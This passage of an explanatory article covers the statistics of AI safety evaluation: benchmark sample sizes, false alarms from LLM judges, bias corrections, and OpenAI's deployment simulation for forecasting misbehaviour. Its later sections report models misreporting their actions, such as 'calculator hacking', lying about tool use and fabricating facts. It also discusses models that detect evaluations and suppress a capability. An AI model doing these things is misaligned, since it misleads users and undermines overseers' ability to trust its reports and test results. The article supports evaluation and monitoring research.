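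| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | <0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |

When harmful outputs occur at a rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites keep the chance of false certification below 5%. At 0.1%, none does, because that would take 2,995 prompts and the largest suite has 2,100. At 0.01%, an evaluator should expect a clean result from any of them.

Two of the suites fit this comparison badly. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

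Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur simulated tests comparing a model with a 1% harm rate to one with a 0.5% rate, at a 5% false-alarm risk. The probability of detecting the difference was 15% with XSTest's number of prompts, 23% with AdvBench's and 59% with SafetyBench's. Although AdvBench is large enough to rule out a 1% rate, it is far too small to show reliably that a new model has halved that rate. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

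Even these figures are hard to apply to developers' published results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm result with both an exact count of cases and an exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

Even if a suite is large enough, its results don't apply to ordinary use unless its prompts resemble those that users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations. On her measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is expected of deliberately harmful requests. The suites may resemble real attacks more closely, but she had no large collection of attack traffic to check this against.

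### Changing the scoring rule or the search

Kaur's lower limit holds for a fixed scoring rule and for outputs drawn independently at a fixed rate, but an evaluator can change the scoring rule. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the instructions to one judge model. Much of the spread came from rewording alone.

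A stricter rule counts more outputs as harmful, so it can raise a category's rate above the minimum certifiable rate. This helps only if the newly counted outputs are more common in unsafe models than in safe ones. For example, counting every mention of a pathogen would make "harm" common enough to measure, but a low count would be weak evidence about whether the model ever gives a working recipe.

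The evaluator can also search for harm more effectively. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a procedure produces harm from an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from a safe one. The likelihood ratio after N failed attempts is

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^N

In a hypothetical example, a skilled attacker's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts that produces harmful outputs at a rate of 0.1% in unsafe models and 0.05% in safe ones, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean responses. The minimum certifiable rate calculated for fixed prompts does not apply to a campaign like the attacker's.

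How much a failed campaign tells us depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀. If the attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns cut the odds that the model is unsafe only 7.6-fold, less than one failure did in the previous example. If the attacker succeeds against 90% of both, a failure is no evidence. The attack success rate that evaluations usually report is therefore not enough to interpret a clean result.

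N also counts attempts rather than messages when an attacker adapts each message to the last reply. A sequence of 100 such messages is one attempt. A second independent attempt requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. An evaluator who counts the messages as 100 trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models already known to be acceptably safe. The measured q₁ will be too high if the model under test detects the evaluation and suppresses the capability while the control does not. The clean result is then weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

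## The limit set by false alarms on benign outputs

A judge's false positives can hide rare harm however many outputs it labels. The detection-limit formula for a known background assumes that the evaluator knows the false positive rate f exactly. In practice, she has to estimate f from human-labelled outputs, and when harm is rare, the number of those labels can limit detection far more than N does.

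### Why the measured rate is too high

On average, the judge correctly flags a share hθ of all outputs and wrongly flags a share f(1 − θ). Adding the two gives:

measured rate = hθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ and then dividing by θ gives the relative error:

relative error = f/θ − (1 − h + f)

Relative to the true rate θ, missed harm lowers the measured rate by 1 − h, which is at most 100%, while false flags raise it by about f/θ, which has no upper limit. When harm is rare, the relative error is therefore roughly f/θ.

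*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts and estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. If the true rate of harmful outputs θ and the false alarm rate f are both 0.1%, and the detection rate h is 0.9, then 100,000 outputs produce 90 true flags and about 100 false ones. The measured rate is 0.19%, which is 90% too high.

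The table applies the same judge to three prevalences.

| True prevalence | True flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 99 | 1.00% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 0.11% | 8% |

At 1% prevalence the measured rate is almost exactly right, but only because the 100 harmful outputs that the judge misses offset the 99 benign ones that it flags. The measured rate is too high below about that prevalence and too low above it. The errors also make improvements look smaller. Cutting the true rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, lowers the measured rate by only 43%.

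A judge can get the rate right while getting every harmful output wrong. If it catches no harmful outputs (h = 0), wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones (f = 0.1%), and 0.1% of all outputs are harmful (θ = 0.1%), the measured rate is 0.0999%. In practice, false positives and false negatives can partly cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether language models recommend items missing from a catalogue, reports a judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Those 24 errors moved the measured rate by only four percentage points. Agreement between a judge's rate and a human rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge labels individual outputs well.

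Based on the formula, Dobi and colleagues write their labelling prompts to make f as low as possible while keeping recall above a set minimum. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect, because label errors inflate it when the true rate is low. When an alert fires, they relabel the same posts and send the flags that most affect the estimate to policy experts.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

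If the evaluator knows h and f, she can undo the bias. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen gave the standard solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Collect the terms in θ:

measured rate = f + (h − f)θ

Then subtract f and divide by h − f:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

In the Pinterest example, subtracting 0.10% from 0.19% leaves 0.09%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.1%. The formula fails if h equals f, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out, because the judge is then equally likely to flag harmful and benign outputs, so its flags carry no information about θ.

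*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to language-model judges. People and the judge label the same calibration set. The evaluator estimates h as the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and f as the share of benign outputs that it flags, then puts both into the formula. (The paper counts correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the algebra is the same.) In its simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

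The correction only requires h and f to be the same in the calibration set and in the outputs under test, even if harm is more common in one than in the other. This is important for rare harm because a random sample might contain no harmful examples, so an evaluator can collect them on purpose to measure recall.

The size of the correction depends on how close the measured rate is to f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. It had a recall of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. For this judge, the formula turns a measured rate of 5% into about 2.1%, but leaves a measured rate of 20% almost unchanged. A measured rate of 3% would become negative.

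### The calibration floor

The corrected estimate is only as good as the estimate of f. Let M₀ be the number of benign outputs in the calibration set, M₁ the number of harmful ones and r the measured rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[ r(1 − r)/N + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/M₀ + θ² h(1 − h)/M₁ ] / (h − f)²

The three terms come from the sampling of outputs, the uncertainty in f and the uncertainty in h. Judging more outputs shrinks the first term towards zero but not the other two. When harm is rare, the third term is tiny because it is multiplied by θ². With enough outputs judged, the uncertainty in f is therefore the largest term, and Dobi and colleagues also identify it as dominant. They set the size of their validation samples by the number of benign posts they need. In the example with θ and f at 0.1%, the variance is lowest with roughly 100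 benign labels for every harmful one.

Suppose people have labelled 10,000 benign outputs and the judge's true f is 0.1%. The judge will flag about 10 of them, with a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2. The estimate of f therefore has a standard deviation of 0.032%. Using the same 5% risks of a false alarm and a miss as before, the detection limit for unlimited N is

3.29 × 0.032% / 0.9 ≈ 0.12%

Judging more outputs cannot bring the limit below this floor. The next table gives the limit in harmful outputs per 100,000, again for a judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1%.

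| Outputs judged | f known exactly | f from 100,000 benign labels | f from 10,000 benign labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146 | 151 | 194 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 55 | 124 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 39 | 116 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 37 | 116 |

With 10,000 benign labels, increasing the number of judged outputs from 100,000 to a million barely changes the detection limit. The floor falls only as 1/√M₀, where M₀ is the number of benign labels, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 1.3 million labels.

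An error in f also shifts every later result in the same direction. If the judge happens to flag 7 of the 10,000 calibration outputs instead of 10, the evaluator will estimate f as 0.07%. A model that never produces harm will then appear to have a harm rate of about 0.03%, and testing it on more outputs will only make that wrong figure look more precise.

A judge with a lower false-flag rate, f, lowers the detection limit, but researchers have to show that f is lower. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 outputs labeled benign, with no false flags among them. At three minutes per label, that is 15,000 hours of reading. Even then, false flags alone could explain a measured harmful-output rate of 1 in 100,000.

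The evaluator might do better without the judge. If people read 10,000 random outputs of the model under test and make no mistakes, the detection limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That is about a quarter of the limit with a judge calibrated on the same number of labels. However, the evaluator can reuse the judge's calibration for other models if the false-alarm rate f stays the same.

When calibration data are scarce, the corrected rate often falls below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of its judge's error rates on a film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which counts how many papers use AI models, sometimes expected more false positives in a rare category than it had positives in total. It calculated growth rates from uncorrected counts.

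According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) allowed for estimated error rates, but their interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) are therefore not quite fair to the 1978 paper when they object, in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, that the Rogan–Gladen estimator treats the test's error rates as known.

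The floor also affects safety certificates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test that certifies a model only if its failure rate is below a chosen ceiling. The test becomes stricter when the calibration set is small, which keeps the risk of certifying an unsafe model near 5% but makes safe models fail the test more often. With a ceiling of 0.05%, a judge with f = 0.1% and 10,000 benign calibration labels, a model that never produces harm would pass only about 42% of the time, however many outputs the judge labelled. Feng and colleagues call the difference between their test and one with known error rates the "Oracle Gap". The 42% is approximate because they warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

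### Better use of the human labels

Suppose an evaluator can afford a fixed number of human labels. Lee and colleagues asked whether she should use them to calibrate a judge, which then labels an unlimited number of outputs, or should estimate the rate from the human labels alone. For rare harm, their answer reduces to a simple condition. Calibrating the judge gives the lower variance only if

f < h(2h − 1)θ

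At 90% recall, the false positive rate f has to be below about 0.72θ. If recall is 50% or less, no false positive rate is low enough. Feng and colleagues similarly find that certifying a lower failure rate requires a better judge.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Neither test involved rare events.

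Other estimators get more out of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's rate on the large set. It then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on a random sample that has both. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-labelled sample)

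Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the lowest variance, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with an estimator based on the efficient influence function, which statisticians use to find the lowest variance a method can achieve. In large samples with yes-or-no labels, this estimator and PPI++ are equivalent and have the lowest variance, followed by ordinary PPI and then Rogan–Gladen.

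The table applies their variance formulas to the judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, assuming unlimited judged outputs. Each entry is the estimate's variance divided by its variance with the same human labels and no judge, so values above 1 mean the judge makes the estimate less precise.

| True prevalence | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.57 |
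| 0.01% | 12.5 | 10.1 | 0.93 |

At 1% prevalence, all three methods reduce variance about as much as collecting four or five times as many human labels would. At 0.01%, Rogan–Gladen and PPI are far worse than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ cuts the variance by only 7%. When harm is rare, the largest fraction of the variance that PPI++ can remove is about recall times precision. At 0.01% that is 0.9 × 8%, or about 7%, because nearly all the flags are false. These figures assume a large sample. At 0.01% prevalence, 10,000 randomly chosen labelled outputs would include only one harmful output on average, so real estimates would be even less reliable.

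Chen and colleagues found a large advantage for PPI++ on common outcomes. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two answers people had preferred on Chatbot Arena, and gave each method human labels for 10% of the comparisons. Rogan–Gladen produced 90% intervals between 0.76 and 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a share between 0 and 1. PPI++ and the efficient estimator produced intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The models were poor judges, with h − f between 0.14 and 0.46, and the formula for the Rogan–Gladen variance divides by the square of that difference. The simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they don't show that the advantage holds for rare harm.

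Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI and PPI++ require a human-labelled calibration set with the same prevalence as the population, so an evaluator can't simply add harmful examples to it. When Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets whose prevalence differed from that of the test set, PPI became biased but Rogan–Gladen did not.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce the variance further by restricting h and f to plausible ranges calculated from the human labels. In their experiments, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. But a wrong range introduces a bias that more data won't remove. Their analysis shows that, at a prevalence of 0.1%, a small error in the assumed f biases the result about 1,000 times as much as an equal error in h.

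### Sharing a calibration set between models

The judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's, so its h and f may differ between models. Using the Rogan–Gladen formula may therefore still require labelling a new calibration set for every model, which is expensive.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With a shared calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 or 15 points.

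When harm is rare, a much smaller difference between models is enough to mislead. Suppose neither of two models produces any harm, but the judge wrongly flags 0.10% of the first model's outputs and 0.15% of the second's. An evaluator who calibrates on the first will conclude that the second has a harm rate of about 0.06%. Such a gap in false flags seems plausible if the second model discusses sensitive subjects more fully. Dobi and colleagues report that their judge's false flags usually fall on borderline material rather than on plainly harmless posts, so f probably depends on how much borderline material there is.

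Fiedler recommends reporting h − f for each model, and the difference between the models, before trusting a comparison. h − f is a good warning sign for common outcomes, but it barely reflects the false alarms that matter most when harm is rare. At 90% recall, h − f is 0.899 when f is 0.1% and 0.8999 when f is 0.01%. Yet at a true prevalence of 0.01%, the judge with the higher f gives a measured rate about 11 times too high, and the judge with the lower f gives one about 1.9 times too high. An evaluator looking for rare harm should report f separately, along with the number of benign labels used to estimate it.

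Those labels should come from the same kind of outputs that the judge will score in the evaluation. A calibration set full of borderline cases makes the estimate of f too high, and one made of easy cases makes it too low. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by sampling their validation posts the same way as the posts they measure. They publish the uncorrected rate and monitor the judge while f is small compared with the measured rate. They apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

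### When the judge flags nothing

Unlike a false alarm, missed harm leaves the evaluator with no flag to investigate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program simulated conversations with five to nine customer messages each. A language model scored the transcripts, a separate automatic gate passed or failed each conversation, and people reviewed the full transcripts and the agent's actions.

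In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate passed every conversation. By the rule of three, its recall for such defects was below about 13% and may have been zero.

If the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −f/(h − f), which is zero or negative. The correction can't recover the 23 defects because it rescales the flags, and there are none. If the evaluator knew that recall was 20%, zero flags in 100 conversations would still put an upper bound of about 3/(0.2 × 100), or 15%, on the defect rate. But if recall might be zero, the defect rate could be as high as 100%. She can only find out by having people review conversations that the gate passed.

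Zhang and colleagues found that the gate did not use the model's quality scores, so its failure is weak evidence about what language models can notice. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the scoring model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed every one. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the model marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

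These were ordering mistakes rather than safety harms, and the simulation deliberately included many difficult conversations, so the recall figures may not apply elsewhere. The silent gate is still a useful warning for harm evaluations, because an evaluator who sees only the final verdicts can't tell a judge that found nothing wrong from one whose findings never reached the report. She can check by inserting known harmful outputs and seeing whether the final verdicts flag them.

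The human review was imperfect too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Reviewers who miss defects make the judge's recall look higher than it is.

### Re-reading every flag

An evaluator can remove much of f's effect on the detection limit by having people re-read every flagged output. Suppose she runs the judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1% on a million outputs, 0.01% of which are harmful. It produces 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. At three minutes each, reading all 1,090 takes about 55 hours. If the readers make no mistakes, the detection limit falls to 0.33 in 100,000, the same as for a judge that produces no false flags. She no longer needs to know f, so the calibration floor disappears.

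This seems well worth 55 hours. But the work grows in proportion to N, so judging 100 million outputs would mean re-reading about 109,000 flags. Human readers also make false alarms. Dobi and colleagues compared language models with a single trained reviewer, using labels from policy experts as the reference. In one policy area, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged benign posts 2.7 percentage points less often than the reviewer, so the reviewer's false positive rate was at least 2.7%. If a reader wrongly confirmed 2.7% of the 1,000 false flags, 27 false flags would remain alongside the 90 true ones. The real number could be higher, because people may also have trouble with the outputs that a judge gets wrong.

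Taking a majority vote of three reviewers lowered the false positive rate in that policy area by 1.9 points and raised recall by 3.3 points, but took three times the labour.

Re-reading flagged outputs does not find the harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge's recall were 20% instead of 90%, the same million outputs would produce 1,020 flags instead of 1,090, and the readers would confirm 20 harmful outputs instead of 90. They could not tell from those 20 whether harmful outputs are rarer than expected or the judge misses more of them. Medical researchers often have the same problem. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results*, notes that estimating a test's error rates usually requires confirming who has the disease and who doesn't, but that doctors usually confirm only the positive results.

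To measure recall on her own outputs, the evaluator has to read some that the judge did not flag. At 90% recall, only 10 of the unflagged outputs are harmful, about 1 in 100,000, so she would have to read around 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. She can get a useful bound by reading fewer. If the readers confirm 90 flags and find no harm in 100,000 random unflagged outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 30 missed cases in the whole set, and so a lower bound of about 75% on the judge's recall. Reading those 100,000 outputs would take 5,000 hours, about 90 times as long as re-reading the flags.

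## A detection limit worked out for ChatGPT traffic

The worked examples so far have used invented rates and judges. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI calculated a detection limit for a real service, ChatGPT, and fixed it before they looked at the data. They did this as part of a larger attempt to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, using a method they call deployment simulation.

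### How the simulation works

The researchers start with real conversations between users and the model currently in service. They draw user messages uniformly at random and delete everything after the chosen message in each conversation. The unreleased candidate model then writes the next response. The share of these responses that show a certain behaviour is the forecast of how common the behaviour will be after release.

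An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The researchers then finalise the grading instructions for every category they track. Of the 20 categories in this study, eleven covered disallowed or unsafe content, such as harassment, and nine covered matters such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking labelled each response. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real responses and compared the rates.

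Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Their "production" rates therefore describe only a filtered part of OpenAI's traffic.

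The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test. The researchers registered them publicly before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. They therefore made all the forecasts they scored before seeing those results, but made some of them after the release.

### Deriving the limit

One registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at or above a stated rate. To choose that rate, the researchers asked how common a behaviour must be for an audit of the production sample to be almost certain to find it.

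They assumed that the audit finds any behaviour that occurs at least m = 10 times in the sample. If a behaviour has prevalence θ and the N sampled responses are independent, its number of occurrences follows a binomial distribution. They then looked for the smallest θ that satisfies

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N responses) ≤ 0.05/10

The division by ten allows for several new behaviours at once. Suppose GPT-5.4 had ten, each with a 5% chance of occurring too rarely to be found. The chance of missing at least one could then be far above 5%. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If each behaviour has at most a 0.5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one of the ten is therefore at most 5%. The rule holds even if the behaviours tend to occur together, but it requires a limit on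 how many there are, and the researchers registered ten as the maximum.

For rare events the binomial distribution is very close to a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. The chance of nine or fewer occurrences falls to 0.5% when the mean is 20.0. With N ≈ 700,000 this gives

θ = 20.0/700,000 = 2.86 in 100,000

The paper calls this number a detectable-incidence threshold, but in Currie's terms it is a detection limit. The decision threshold is the count of ten. The paper also uses α for its 5% risk of a miss, which Currie called β. It does not calculate a false-alarm risk, because a separate review has to approve each new behaviour before it counts.

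The next table shows how the limit changes when one or two of the assumptions do.

| Assumptions | Average occurrences needed | Limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As registered | 20.0 | 2.86 |
| Up to 100 new behaviours instead of ten | 23.7 | 3.39 |
| Only one new behaviour | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| One occurrence is enough to find a behaviour | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| One occurrence is enough, and only one new behaviour | 3.0 | 0.43 |
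| The audit notices half of the occurrences | 40.0 | 5.71 |
| 200,000 responses instead of 700,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The fifth row uses the rule of three. Most of the difference between its limit and the registered limit comes from requiring ten occurrences. Allowing for ten times as many new behaviours would raise the limit by less than a fifth.

The assumption about recall is much harder to defend. Suppose the audit detects each occurrence with probability h and must detect ten. The average number detected is hNθ, which must again reach 20, so the limit becomes 20/(hN). The limit doubles to 5.7 in 100,000 if the audit detects half of the occurrences, and rises to 14.3 in 100,000 if it detects one in five.

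Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of the audit's recall, because it concerns a single and fairly common behaviour.

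The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new misaligned behaviour, as the researchers had predicted. If their assumptions hold, this is good evidence that no such behaviour occurs at a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 or higher. But a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only about a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times in the audited conversations.

### The floor of 1 in 200,000

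OpenAI's post about the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a different figure. It says that in these experiments the method "can't be expected to measure behaviors" rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That is 0.5 in 100,000, just over a sixth of the limit for new behaviours. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI arrived at this figure.

The higher figure is the rate at which an audit should find a behaviour that nobody has described, while the post's floor applies to measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. Measuring is easier in one respect, because a grader that already has a description can flag a single case. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, a sample of 700,000 responses contains 3.5 cases on average. It has a 97% chance of containing at least one case, but only about a 0.3% chance of containing the ten that the audit is assumed to need.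 Even if the grader makes no mistakes, an estimate based on 3.5 cases is rough, with a standard deviation of about half its value.

Both figures are far above the rates that matter for the worst harms. OpenAI's example is a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct for the oversampling.

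### How good the forecasts were

According to OpenAI, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were much larger.

Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses, from Williams and colleagues.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
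|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was best at forecasting whether a large change would be an increase or a decrease. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real conversations that had previously led to misbehaviour. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts for 7.

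Part of this gap is a detection problem. The Challenging Prompts produced no harmful extremist content from any of the four models, so they couldn't show whether its rate had risen or fallen. The three resulting ties account for half of their six errors. Some of the "large" changes were also tiny in absolute terms. Extremist content fell from 2.0 to 0.8 in 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or from about four cases to about two in samples of 200,000, which could easily be chance. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times.

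The researchers also compared the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the production counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study doesn't support the hypothesis that simulating a release beats assuming no change. The simulation's estimate was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes. But they can't tell before release which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the others.

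The simulation scored better than rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts, both on average and in six of nine categories. However, the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results, and the correction weakened the evidence (the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047). They say the result should not be called confirmatory.

The forecast and production rates could agree closely and still both be wrong, because the same graders labelled both sets of outputs and could make the same false flags in each.

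### When the simulation differs from deployment

The forecast for calculator hacking had the largest error. The forecast rate was 1.7 in 100,000, and the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, also too low but much closer.

Chance in sampling does not explain the difference between the simulated and production rates. A rate of 1.7 in 100,000 means three or four cases in 200,000 simulated responses. With three cases, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is 3.9 in 100,000, and the production rate was nine times higher than that bound. The bound would have been correct for the simulated responses, but calculator hacking was much rarer in them than in real use.

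To find out why, the researchers measured the effects of the environment (the software and tools around the model) and the prompts separately. For the environment, they had GPT-5.4 respond again to prompts from its own production traffic. Any difference between those responses and the real ones has to come from the environment. For the prompts, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated responses to its own users' prompts with its simulated responses to GPT-5.2's users' prompts. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfectly reproduced environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that they generated the simulated responses with a different software pipeline from the one used in production. They have since fixed this.

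We can put such a mismatch into the detection limit. Suppose a behaviour occurs b times as often in deployment as in simulation. An audit of simulated responses will then find it reliably only if

deployment rate ≥ b × detection limit on simulated responses

For calculator hacking, b was about 21. If the researchers had audited 700,000 simulated responses under the same assumptions as before, their detection limit would have been a simulated rate of 2.86 in 100,000. Calculator hacking would have reached that limit only at a deployment rate of about 59 in 100,000, which is above its actual rate of 35.2. But an audit of 700,000 production responses would almost certainly have contained enough cases.

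A larger simulation lowers the limit on simulated responses but doesn't change b, which is unknown for a behaviour that nobody has seen. Such a behaviour may never occur in simulation if it depends on a tool that the simulation lacks, or on requests that users will make only once they have the new model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting old conversations would not help in that case. A small limit on simulated traffic is therefore not a limit on deployment unless there is separate evidence that the two are similar.

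OpenAI's later reports give some of that evidence. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI suspects that even removing personal details from conversations caused false flags for fabricated facts. The simulation had improved by June. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compares real GPT-5.5 responses with simulated ones on GPT-5.5's traffic, and reports that the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour.

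That comparison tests the environment, not the forecasts made before a release. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since April, so the GPT-5.5 release did not provide a second test of the whole method. The same card reports no calculator hacking in the simulated responses of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. Given the earlier error, it would be sensible to wait for production data before concluding that the behaviour has gone.

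The simulation also covers only one response at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the chat forecasts, but this may not hold for agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. After incidents with a long-running model inside the company, OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match real deployment in task length as well as task distribution.

### Whether the model can tell

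A model may also behave differently because a conversation looks like a test. In ordinary chat, this seems to be a much smaller problem for the simulation than for traditional evaluations. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. Obvious format features, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for most of its classifications.

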